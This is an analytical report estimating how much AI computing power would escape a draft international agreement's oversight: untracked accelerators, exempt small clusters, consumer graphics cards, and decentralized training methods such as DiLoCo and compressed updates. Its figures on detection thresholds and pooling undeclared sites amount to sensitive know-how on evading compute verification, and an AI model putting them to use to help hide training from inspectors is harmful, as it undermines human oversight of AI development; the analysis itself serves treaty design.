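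Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million held by Chinese and other owners, which would leave "on the order of a million" with no identifiable owner after a proper search. They give no calculation for this, and the figure is smaller than the plausible error in the subtraction. Epoch's estimate of the Nvidia hardware that reached China in 2024 and 2025 despite US export controls is similar in size, at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Epoch assumes that none of it came from the largest customers' purchases, so it would make up 9 to 48 percent of the "other" category. A million is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude, but half a million or two million would fit the evidence about as well.

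Customs data offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, nearly twice Chinese companies' share in Epoch's ownership count. Adding the 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e to their official purchases would raise their share to between 7 and 13 percent of the end-2025 stock, a range that includes the customs figure. The match is only suggestive, because the two counts cover different periods and measure different things (location and ownership).

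These figures describe the end of 2025, and the world stock has probably doubled since. If other owners kept their share, they now have about 7 million H100e. The trend in that share is unclear. The five largest companies' share of the stock rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, but Nvidia said its other customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026.

### Why so few chips have a public address

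Researchers know much less about where chips are than about who owns them. Epoch has searched permits, company documents and satellite images to find the largest AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the facilities Epoch identified held 15 percent of the stock, or about 3 million H100e. At least 12.7 million H100e therefore had a known owner but no publicly identified site.

Epoch's project leaves out the other 85 percent because it covers only facilities large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, and because several million of the H100e sold by then were not yet running anywhere. A government could find more of this capacity by requiring owners to declare their sites, which a research institute cannot do. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to enter a regime through such declarations, leaving inspectors to search for the rest. Seven companies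 own 78 percent of the stock, so their declarations alone could cover most of it.

The 15 percent figure is mainly a reason to be cautious about estimating the remainder from published lists of data centers. Those lists cover a small sample of the chips, and Epoch deliberately drew that sample from the largest sites.

### What is known about the size of clusters

The ideal source for estimating how much computing power an exemption leaves out would be a table of the number of clusters of each size, from one chip to several hundred thousand. The closest available dataset starts at sizes far above the exemption. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public information on about 500 systems that came into use between 2019 and early 2025. It includes a system only if it had at least 1 percent of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputer when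 it started up.

This cutoff rises over time. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s, and 1 percent of it was 276 chips, or about 35 H100e in FP16. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips of the H100 generation, and the cutoff was about 2,000 H100e. A cluster at the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100e is less than a hundredth of that size. Pilz and colleagues came across systems below the cutoff and excluded 85 of them, but they weren't looking for systems that small.

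The dataset is also thin above the cutoff. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers 10 to 20 percent of all AI supercomputer capacity, and the coverage is uneven:

- By chip, it includes 20 to 37 percent of the H100s made before 2025 and about 12 percent of the A100s, but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for China.
- By owner, it includes 43 percent of Meta's stock, 20 percent of Microsoft's and none of Apple's.

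Missing systems would matter less if they resembled the ones in the dataset. Pilz and colleagues think the dataset broadly represents how computing power is divided among countries and sectors, but they give a good reason to doubt that it represents cluster sizes. A company may gain investors' attention by announcing its largest system, but it has no incentive to publish the number and size of its smaller ones. The dataset therefore almost certainly makes the typical cluster look larger than it is.

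Pilz and colleagues note that individuals and small research groups buy some AI chips, but expect "the vast majority" to end up in systems large enough to meet their definition. If that means 95 percent, all smaller clusters together held about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The total would be about 2 million at 90 percent and 200,000 at 99 percent. Only part of any of these totals would be in clusters of 16 H100e or fewer.

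Data-center counts approach the problem from the number of sites. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated how many data centers of all kinds exist, using ranges that they think have a 70 percent chance of containing the true number:

| Power capacity | Data centers worldwide | Roughly how many H100s that power could run |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 80 or more |
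| Above 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 8,000 or more |
| Above 100 MW | 110 to 225 | 80,000 or more |

The last column lists how many chips each site could power, using Pilz and Heim's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten round to about 100 H100e per 0.1 MW. Most sites have few AI chips or none. Data centers mainly run websites, banking, video and company software, and Pilz and Heim believe that only a small fraction of even the large ones host a considerable AI cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that AI used less than 20 percent of data centers' electricity.

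These works contain almost no data on the distribution between 1 and about 100 H100e, the range that matters for an exemption. Scher and Thiergart name universities and small startups as typical owners of small numbers of AI chips, and suggest offering them tax incentives to move their hardware into larger data centers. They do not estimate how many such owners there are. Pilz and colleagues find that governments and universities own less than 20 percent of the computing power in their dataset, but that share consists of supercomputers, so it is weak evidence about the servers in university departments. A regulator who wanted the real distribution would probably have to get it from server manufacturers and distributors, who know how many machines went into each order.

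### A bound on the exempt clusters

Without a distribution, it is still possible to multiply a number of sites by the most that each may hold. Taking the top of Pilz and Heim's range and the MIRI draft's limit:

**30,000 sites × 16 H100e = 480,000 H100e**

That is 2.4 percent of the end-2025 stock and about a seventh of what the "other" owners held. It is slightly less than xAI, a leading AI developer, owned at the time.

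The calculation overstates the total in one respect, because it assumes every data center in the world has a full exempt cluster, when most have no AI chips. Many small owners that do have them would have less than the maximum. If each site had one server with eight H100s, the total would be 240,000 H100e. If each had sixteen 80 GB A100s, the most the draft's memory limit allows, the total would be about 150,000 H100e in FP16. That would take 480,000 chips, roughly a quarter of all the A100s Nvidia ever sold.

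But the number of sites could be too low. Sixteen H100s need about 20 kilowatts, a fifth of the power of the smallest data centers that Pilz and Heim counted. The two servers that hold them can fit in a laboratory or office building that no list of data centers includes. The 480,000 is therefore an upper bound only if there are no more places with a few accelerators than there are data centers, and there is no good evidence on whether that is true. If there were 100,000 such places with 16 H100e each, the total would be 1.6 million H100e.

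Chip ownership sets a firmer but much higher upper limit on the computing power in exempt clusters. The seven large companies keep nearly all their chips in big data centers, so exempt clusters must draw almost entirely on the 4.5 million H100e held by Chinese and other owners. The true figure must be far below 4.5 million, because reaching it would take 280,000 full exempt clusters and leave nothing for the smaller cloud companies, the national laboratories or Tesla.

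### How the total moves with the limit

In practice, the exempt total does not rise in direct proportion to the limit, as it would if every site held as much as the limit allowed. For example, raising the limit from 16 to 100 H100e adds nothing at a laboratory that owns only one server, at least until it buys more.

To illustrate how much this matters, suppose that the 3.36 million H100e of other owners were spread evenly over cluster sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that clusters of 1 to 10 H100e held as much in total as those of 10 to 100, and so on up to 100,000. Each of the five tenfold ranges would then hold about 670,000 H100e. The last column of the table gives the total H100e in clusters at or below the limit.

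| Limit (H100e) | 10,000 full sites | 30,000 full sites | Even spread over sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80,000 | 240,000 | 610,000 |
| 16 | 160,000 | 480,000 | 810,000 |
| 100 | 1 million | 3 million | 1.3 million |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 30 million | 2.0 million |

Multiplying a limit of 1,000 by the number of sites gives an implausible 30 million H100e, more than the whole end-2025 stock. If they were all H100s, their servers would draw about 38 gigawatts, while Pilz and Heim estimate that the entire data-center industry consumes about 45 gigawatts. For a limit that high, the 4.5 million H100e held by Chinese and other owners is a more useful ceiling.

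The even spread probably overstates how much computing power is in small clusters. It implies about 270,000 clusters of 16 H100e or fewer, averaging 3 H100e each. It also puts 11 percent of the world's stock in clusters below 2,000 H100e, which is hard to reconcile with the "vast majority" that Pilz and colleagues expect in larger systems. Still, the ownership data doesn't rule out an even spread.

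For the MIRI limit, a range of about 100,000 to 800,000 H100e at the end of 2025 seems fair, and 480,000 is a reasonable figure to use in later calculations. Accelerators sold before Epoch's count begins would add to that figure.

The MIRI drafters left open whether the limit should be 8 or 16 H100e, and the effect of that choice depends on how much small owners hold. If they typically own as much as the limit allows, choosing 8 would halve the exempt total. If cluster sizes are spread evenly, it would remove only a quarter, because most of the exempt computing power would already be in clusters below 8. Negotiators who chose 8 would be accepting thousands more inspections without knowing how large the reduction would be. Raising the limit to 100 looks risky in either case, since it would leave more than a million H100e outside the agreement unless the number of sites is near the bottom of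 Pilz and Heim's range or many sites are below the limit.

### The clusters that are too large to be exempt and too small to find

The real remainder also includes covered clusters that nobody has declared or located, and these could easily have more computing power than the exempt ones. One cluster of 10,000 H100e has as much computing power as 625 exempt clusters of the maximum size, and 48 clusters of 10,000 would equal the entire 480,000 H100e.

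Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite searches to become unreliable below about 10,000 H100e, and the MIRI drafters are unsure whether sites with 1,000 chips could be found. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think that is too little to make power use a good way of finding a site.

The 10 MW threshold comes from a single analysis, which tested a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show the capacity at which detection starts to fail.

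The amount of computing power that 10 MW can run also depends on the chip. CoreWeave's fleet used about 1,470 watts per H100 in 2024, including the rest of the server but not the cooling, so 10 MW would run about 6,800 H100s. With B300s, which Epoch puts at about 2,260 watts each, the same power would run 4,400 chips, equivalent to 11,000 H100e. About 10,000 H100e is a fair summary of that range, but the figure will rise as chips become more efficient.

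Power readings alone would not reveal undeclared clusters, because a data center that runs AI draws power much like one that does not. Hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges can have similarly steady loads. A site with 1,000 H100e draws about 1 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten can say only that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers are at least that large. If 480 of those data centers, or between 1.6 and 36 percent of them, each held an undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100e, together they would match the bound on all exempt clusters.

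Scher and Thiergart therefore argue for tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, and a sales record is equally informative whether the buyer puts the chips in a large data center or a basement. This argument is persuasive for new chips, but tracking those already sold depends on old sales records, and the public ones are too incomplete for Epoch to identify every owner. Governments should be able to identify considerably more owners because they can compel sellers to disclose their records, though nobody has published an estimate of how many more.

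If Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about a million H100e is right and inspectors never find those chips, the undeclared part of the remainder would be about twice as large as the exempt part. The two parts overlap, though. Revenue-based estimates can't identify an owner as small as a laboratory with one server, so some of the million H100e without a known owner must be in exempt clusters. Depending on the size of the overlap, the accelerators outside the regime would have totaled 1 to 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 5 to 7 percent of the stock.

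## How much computing power is in consumer graphics cards?

Gaming PCs hold far more computing power on paper than the 1 to 1.5 million H100e of accelerators that might stay outside a regime. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

**cards sold per year × years in use × speed per card = total speed**

If roughly 40 million cards are sold each year, last five years and average 50 TFLOP/s, there are 200 million cards in use with a total speed of 10^22 FLOP/s. Dividing by the H100's FP16 speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s gives about 10 million H100e. The sales figures are good, the lifetime is a reasonable guess, and the average speed is the hardest of the three to estimate.

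### Cards sold and cards still working

Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm, publishes quarterly shipment figures for "add-in boards", the trade's name for graphics cards that plug into a desktop PC. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports shipments of 44.8 million for 2025 and 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports 12.5 million for the second quarter, up 10% from the first, which implies about 11.4 million for the first quarter.

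Sales were lower in 2024, at about 35 million cards if the pace of the first three quarters held. TechPowerUp (2024) reported Jon Peddie Research's counts of 8.7 and 9.5 million for the first two quarters, and the firm's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) gave 8.1 million for the third. Makers therefore shipped around 115 million cards from January 2024 to September 2026. If they shipped 38 million a year before that, sales over the five years to September 2026 add up to 200 million cards. The total is about 160 million over four years and about 240 million over six.

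The firm's forecasts suggest that people keep a card for a little under five years. In mid-2026 it expected 193 million cards to be in use at the end of 2030, which equals slightly more than four and a half years of its forecast sales. These forecasts are unsteady, though. In December 2024 the firm expected 119 million for 2028, and a year later Peddie's *Global add-in board market* (2025) forecast 152 million for 2029.

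Cards often work longer than their first owners keep them. The RTX 3060, which Nvidia released in 2021, is still one of the two most common cards among PC gamers. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) found little data on when cards fail and assumed an average life of six years. Since unused cards still count toward the remainder, five years is more likely too short than too long.

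### The same card can count as 0.21 or 0.42 H100e

Nvidia's fastest gaming card is the RTX 5090. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists it at 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillion operations per second, which looks like more than three H100s. Its speed in ordinary training is a sixteenth of that. The detailed figures in HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, a third-party database, show where the factor of sixteen comes from:

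- The advertised speed assumes that half the numbers in a table are zeros, in a fixed pattern that the chip can skip. Training doesn't normally produce such tables. Without the skipping, the card reaches about 1,676 TFLOP/s.
- That speed is for four-bit numbers. With eight bits it falls to 838, and with sixteen bits to 419.
- Each entry in the resulting table is a sum of many products. If the card keeps the running sum in 32 bits instead of sixteen, its speed halves again, to 209.5 TFLOP/s.

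The precision of the last step is called accumulation precision. A 16-bit sum can lose small additions. In FP16, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050, so a running sum that reaches 2,048 stays there no matter how many times the computer adds 1. Training adds up many small values, so it normally uses 32-bit sums.

An H100 reaches its 989 TFLOP/s with 32-bit sums. The RTX 5090 is worth 0.21 H100e when it also uses 32-bit sums, but 0.42 if someone manages to train with 16-bit sums and keep the errors under control. Nvidia's other recent gaming cards also run half as fast with 32-bit sums, so assuming 16-bit sums could raise the total from 10 million H100e to nearly 20 million. The estimates below use 32-bit sums.

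Switching to eight-bit numbers makes less difference. Like the H100, the RTX 40 and 50 series run twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, so their H100e value stays the same. Older gaming cards have no FP8 mode, so their H100e value halves.

### Which cards people own

Shipment counts don't show how many of the 200 million cards are fast. The best public evidence comes from a voluntary monthly survey of the hardware used by customers of Steam, Valve's online game store. The table below combines each model's share of surveyed users with its speed from Nvidia's specifications. The Geek's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam. RTX 3060 потеряла лидерство* reports the November 2026 shares for seven of the models.

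Shares for the other four cards are older. HotHardware reported the RTX 5060 Ti's share for July 2026, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* (2025) gives the RTX 4070's share for November 2025. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 5090 is more popular among Steam users* (2025) gives the RTX 5090's share for June 2025, and that share has probably grown since. Digital Trends' *The RTX 4090 is more popular on Steam than any AMD GPU* gives the RTX 4090's share from before the RTX 50 series.

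| Card | Memory (GB) | Share of Steam PCs | Peak FP16 speed (TFLOP/s) | H100e per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 0.18% | 210 | 0.21 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 0.96% | 165 | 0.17 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 | 1.84% | 113 | 0.11 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 | 3.91% | 62 | 0.06 |
| RTX 4070 | 12 | 2.16% | 58 | 0.06 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 or 16 | 2.4% | 47 | 0.05 |
| RTX 5060 | 8 | 3.20% | 38 | 0.04 |
| RTX 4060 | 8 | 3.44% | 30 | 0.03 |
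| RTX 3060 | mostly 12 | 3.74% | 25 | 0.03 |
| RTX 3050 | mostly 8 | 3.26% | 18 | 0.02 |
| GTX 1650 | 4 | 2.41% | 6 | 0.01 |

Weighted by their shares, these eleven models average 46 TFLOP/s. But they make up only 27.5 percent of Steam PCs, and the list includes the fastest cards while leaving out many slow old ones. To estimate the average for all desktop cards, we can assume that 60 percent of the surveyed PCs have one and that the rest are laptops or have no separate graphics chip. The average is then 35 TFLOP/s if the unlisted desktop cards are as slow as an RTX 3060, and 53 TFLOP/s if they are as fast as an RTX 4070. The round value of 50 is therefore toward the upper end of what the survey supports.

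The table leaves out AMD and Intel cards, but including them would not change the total greatly. TechPowerUp put Nvidia's share of card shipments at 88 percent in mid-2024. Even if the other makers' cards were twice as fast as Nvidia's on average, they would raise the total by about 27 percent.

Steam's sample is a bigger worry, because it can change sharply from one month to the next. Khan (2026), in *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%*, reported that the RTX 5070 went from 2.87 to 9.42 percent of PCs in February 2026, which is faster than any card sells. Club386's *Valve’s latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack* (2026) noted that the share of users whose language was Simplified Chinese jumped by about 31 percentage points in the same month, so Valve had evidently sampled a different mix of people. Such swings change the average speed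 fairly little. Using 9.42 percent for the RTX 5070 in the table raises the average of the listed models only from 46 to 49 TFLOP/s.

The survey also misses cards that people use for work. Offices and laboratories rarely install Steam. In PCs with several cards, Valve now records only the graphics chip with the most memory, according to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026). Both omissions probably make the fastest cards look rarer than they are, since people who buy cards for AI work favor fast models with a lot of memory.

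That gap could matter, because one RTX 5090 is as fast as eight RTX 3060s. Based on the Steam shares, the RTX 5080, 4090 and 5090 make up about 5 percent of desktop cards but between 13 and 19 percent of the computing power. Makers have shipped about 80 million cards since the start of 2025. If 5 percent of them were RTX 5090s (an illustrative share), those 4 million cards would total 850,000 H100e, more than the central estimate of 480,000 for all the exempt accelerator clusters. A negotiator would learn more from Nvidia's RTX 5090 sales than from another year of survey data.

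Multiplying 160 to 240 million cards by an average of 35 to 53 TFLOP/s per card gives roughly 6 to 13 million H100e, with the middle at about 9 million. Steam probably undercounts the fastest cards, so 10 million is still a fair working figure.

### A quarter of the data-center stock, and falling behind

By the end of September 2026, chip companies had sold data-center chips totaling more than 40 million H100e. Desktop graphics cards therefore have about a quarter as much computing power as those chips, down from about half at the end of 2025. Converting the graphics cards to Epoch AI's eight-bit unit would lower their total by perhaps a tenth.

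Data centers' lead over consumer graphics cards in computing power is growing. Peddie's *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (2026) counts 3.75 million data-center GPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, a third of the number of desktop cards. If each matched Nvidia's B300, at 2.5 H100e, those GPUs would add 9.4 million H100e. The 11.2 million desktop cards would add only about 0.7 million H100e, even if the average new card were as fast as an RTX 5070.

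Consumer graphics cards hold seven to ten times as much computing power as the accelerators that might stay outside a consolidation agreement. Their exemption is therefore the largest in the MIRI draft by peak speed. Nobody can assume, though, that the cards' owners could or would work together.

### Laptops, consoles and Macs

Shipment data give a rough count of laptop graphics chips. Jon Peddie Research estimates that 72.8 million PC GPUs of all kinds shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Of these, 54.9 million were integrated graphics, which are small GPUs built into the main processor, according to IT之家's *JPR 数据：全球 PC 客户端 CPU 出货量 2026Q3 同比 -6.5%、环比 -3.4%* (2026). Subtracting those and the 11.2 million desktop cards leaves 6.7 million laptop chips. This result could be off by a million or so, because the firm's two releases give different figures for the fall in desktop shipments that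 quarter, 4 and 9.9 percent.

At 6.7 million a quarter, five years of sales come to about 130 million laptop chips. They are slower than desktop cards with the same name because a laptop can't supply as much power or remove as much heat. The laptop RTX 5090 is about half as fast as the desktop card, at 89 to 114 TFLOP/s depending on its power limit, based on the specifications in HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*. If the average laptop chip is also half as fast as the average desktop card, laptops add about 3.3 million H100e.

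The numbers for consoles and Macs in this table are illustrative round values:

| Hardware | Units | Average FP16 speed (TFLOP/s) | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards | 200 million | 50 | 10 million |
| Laptop graphics chips | 130 million | 25 | 3.3 million |
| Games consoles | 100 million | 20 | 2 million |
| Macs | 100 million | 4 | 0.4 million |

Sony rates the PlayStation 5 at 10.3 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, which corresponds to about 20 TFLOP/s in 16-bit. But consoles run only software that their maker has approved, so leaving their 2 million H100e out of the total is more realistic than including them.

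All but the most expensive Macs are slow by the standards of gaming PCs. But a Mac can hold a larger model than a gaming card of the same speed, because Apple's chips share one pool of memory between the processor and the graphics unit. Steam's survey is little help in counting Macs, because people who buy a computer for games seldom choose one. Macs made up 2.25 percent of the systems in the November 2026 survey, according to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026).

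The table leaves out integrated graphics in ordinary PCs. They account for three quarters of PC GPUs, but each is slow and has to share the computer's main memory.

### Why earlier estimates came out lower

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated the total computing power of the world's GPUs and TPUs in early 2023. It took annual GPU spending from market reports and multiplied each year's spending by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought at the time. It then removed the chips that had probably failed and added up the rest. The estimate was 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41 × 10^21 to 7.77 × 10^21. Google's TPUs made up less than 1 percent of the total.

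Dividing that result by the H100's 16-bit (FP16) speed gives 4 million H100e, but this mixes two number formats. AI Impacts counted 32-bit arithmetic, and the matrix units in recent Nvidia cards do 16-bit arithmetic twice as fast. Measured in 32-bit arithmetic, the new estimate for desktop cards and laptops together is about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 1.7 times the AI Impacts figure and within its range.

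Faster cards can explain the remaining difference. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* puts the RTX 4090 at 82.6 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, 132 percent more than its predecessor, the RTX 3090, and most RTX 4090s reached buyers after the AI Impacts estimate. The match between the estimates is looser than it looks, though, because AI Impacts also included data-center GPUs and probably integrated graphics, and could not tell exactly what the market reports covered.

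An informal online calculation from around 2021 gave a much lower figure, at most 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 1.2 million H100e. It multiplied 12 million cards a year by five years and by 20 TFLOP/s, the sixteen-bit speed of an RTX 2080. Both the card count and the speed are too low for a present-day estimate. Makers now ship about 12 million cards a quarter, so the 12 million may have been a quarterly figure used as an annual one. The 20 TFLOP/s leaves out the RTX 2080's faster matrix units. The new estimate uses 200 million cards instead of 60 million, and 50 TFLOP/s instead of 20, which accounts for the whole eightfold difference.

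### How much of it has enough memory

At 16 bytes per parameter, an 8 GB card can train a model of at most half a billion parameters, and a 32 GB card can train one of at most 2 billion. Training the 70-billion-parameter model from the discussion of older accelerators would require at least 35 RTX 5090s, which have 32 GB each, or at least 140 cards with 8 GB. Cards with little memory may be impractical for training a large model however fast they are, which is a reason to break down the total by memory size.

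Valve's memory figures fluctuate even more than its model shares. IT之家 reported that in November 2026, 35 percent of Steam PCs had 8 GB of graphics memory, 21 percent had 12 GB, 17 percent had 16 GB and 2.3 percent had 24 GB. The 16 GB share had fallen by more than nine points in a month. In July, 36 percent of PCs had 16 GB or more, according to TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026). In August 2025, only 6.8 percent had a 16 GB card.

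Sales can't explain such swings. HotHardware suspected a quirk in the survey, because the most common card available with 16 GB, the RTX 5060 Ti, had a share of only 2.4 percent. Integrated graphics may be part of the problem. TweakTown pointed out that the memory shares include them, and the main memory they borrow can be counted as graphics memory. Laptops have the opposite effect, because they tend to have less graphics memory than desktops.

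| Memory per card | Share of desktop cards | Computing power (H100e) | Share of the 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB or more | 75–80% | about 9.5 million | 95% |
| 16 GB or more | about 20% (10–36%) | about 3.6 million (2–6.5 million) | 36% (20–65%) |
| 24 GB or more | 2–5% | 0.7–1.7 million | 7–17% |

The table applies the survey's shares to 200 million desktop cards. The assumed averages are 10 TFLOP/s for cards below 8 GB, 90 TFLOP/s for cards with at least 16 GB, and 165 TFLOP/s (the RTX 4090's figure) for cards with at least 24 GB. The low end of the last row comes from the RTX 4090 and 5090 shares in the earlier table, and the high end from the survey's 24 GB share in October 2026.

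Excluding cards with less than 8 GB of memory removes a fifth or more of the cards but hardly any computing power. Raising the minimum to 24 GB removes at least four fifths of the total computing power. The remainder is about equal to the computing power of the accelerators that might stay outside the regime, and it is spread across 4 to 10 million cards. If negotiators decided to control some consumer cards, a rule based on memory would cover the most useful ones while leaving nearly all gamers unaffected.

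### What a room full of gaming cards would cost

It takes 76 RTX 5090s to reach 16 H100e, the MIRI draft's threshold for a covered cluster, or 38 if speed is measured with sixteen-bit accumulation. If all graphics memory counts towards the draft's separate memory limit of 1,280 GB, the largest exempt set is 40 cards, which have exactly that much memory and a combined speed of 8.5 H100e by the first measure.

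Gaming cards are much cheaper than accelerators for the same peak speed. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. At that price, 76 cards cost about $152,000, while the MIRI drafters put the cost of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Buying 300 cards would cost about $600,000 and provide about 64 H100e, which would cost around $2 million in H100s.

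These prices understate the full cost. The cards need computers to run in, and an assumed $1,000 per card for those would bring the total for the set of 300 to $900,000. The launch price is also out of date. Peddie attributes the drop in sales in late 2026 to memory and component costs that pushed card prices beyond what many buyers would pay. Still, an RTX 5090 would have to cost about $6,600 before it lost its advantage in peak speed per dollar, or about $5,600 if the cost of the computers is counted too.

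An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so 300 of them need about 170 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as H100s with the same total speed. The cards are cheaper for the same peak speed, but they lack the H100's direct chip-to-chip links, so a training run would get less out of each H100e of graphics cards than out of each H100e of accelerators.

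## How much of this capacity could work on a single training run?

A reasonable estimate is that about 1 percent of this capacity could work on a single training run, though anything from 0.1 percent to nearly 10 percent is possible. Those chips would also accomplish less than the same chips in one data center. The training-time formula accounts for the first loss with the participation share and the second with pooling efficiency. Researchers have measured the quality lost in pooling for up to about a hundred sites. The participation share has to be estimated from precedents, none of which fits well.

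In 2024, Scher and Thiergart warned that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. MIRI found through modeling in 2026 that small sites working together could do training that the draft agreement forbids, though less efficiently.

### Why the sites must exchange updates

The most common way to spread training over many machines is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model, works through its own share of a batch of text, and calculates how every parameter should change. The sites then average these changes and each applies the average, which keeps their copies identical. Without this exchange, ten sites would end up with ten different models, each with a tenth of the training.

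After every batch, then, a site sends one number for each parameter and receives one back. Inside a data center this takes little time. Over a home connection it takes so long that the speed of the chips hardly matters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an example with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second:

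- DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in batches of 63 million. That makes about 235,000 updates.
- Each update moves 671 billion numbers of 32 bits in each direction, or 43 trillion bits. At 60 megabits per second, this takes about 8 days.
- At 8 days each, 235,000 updates take 1.9 million days, or about 5,000 years.

On the same connection, a model could have at most about 600 million parameters if each exchange had to finish within ten minutes. Any group that wants to train a larger model over the internet has to reduce the traffic.

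### Fewer and smaller exchanges

The best-known method for this is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. All sites start from the same parameters. Each trains its own copy on its own data for a set number of steps, typically between 30 and 500, without contacting the others. It then subtracts the new parameters from the old ones and sends the difference. The sites average these differences and apply the average to the old parameters with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds. Every site continues from the result.

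Exchanging data only once every 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold and reduces Epoch's 5,000 years to about ten, so a home line is still too slow. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to estimate the bandwidth that a 671-billion-parameter model would need for its chips to spend half their time computing. The model would need 324 gigabits per second with an exchange at every step, and 1.7 gigabits per second with one every 300 steps. The second figure is nearly 30 times the typical home upload speed.

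Longer gaps also lower the quality of the model. The copies diverge between exchanges, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the average of their changes is then a worse match for the update that closely synchronized training would have made. The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are affected less. Charles and colleagues tested gaps of up to 300 steps and found that they were. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite for a gap of 1,000 steps, which barely affected a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Both results could be right, since they cover different gaps and the smallest model in the second study trained on different text. But they give little reason to expect that a very large model could go a thousand steps between exchanges without losing quality.

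The other way to cut traffic is to compress what the sites send. They can round each number to 8, 4 or even 2 bits instead of 32, and they can send only the largest changes. Both methods discard information. To limit the damage, each site records what it left out and adds it to later messages.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used all of these techniques to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Since the sites also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, each one uploaded about 4,400 times less than if it had sent every change in full at every step. The saving on downloads was smaller, because each site had to fetch the compressed changes of all the others.

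Sites can also keep computing while their messages are on the way, so a slow connection delays training less, but they then continue from out-of-date parameters. *LACCO* (2026) compares several versions of this idea on a model with 134 million parameters, measuring loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. With 16 copies, ordinary DiLoCo reached a loss of 3.143. An earlier method that overlaps computing and sending reached 3.445, a large gap at this scale, while the new method reached 3.154. It seems possible to hide the waiting time without much harm to the model, but only with the right method.

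### Dividing the model itself

Pipeline parallelism splits the model between sites. One site holds the first few layers, the next holds the following ones, and so on. Each site sends its intermediate results to the next site and sends corrections back to the previous one. No site needs to hold the whole model, so this method can use chips with little memory.

It also becomes more practical as models grow. If the layers become twice as wide, the sites send twice as much data but do four times as much arithmetic, so communication takes a smaller share of the total time. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis Research cut the traffic by up to a further factor of 100 by restricting the intermediate results to a limited set of patterns. Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and one with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

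Plain pipeline parallelism calculates the same updates as training in one place, so it makes training slower but doesn't make the model worse. Every batch has to pass through every site in the chain, and one slow or absent site holds up the rest. Compressing the intermediate results does change the calculation, and nobody has published a measurement of how much this reduces the quality of a very large model.

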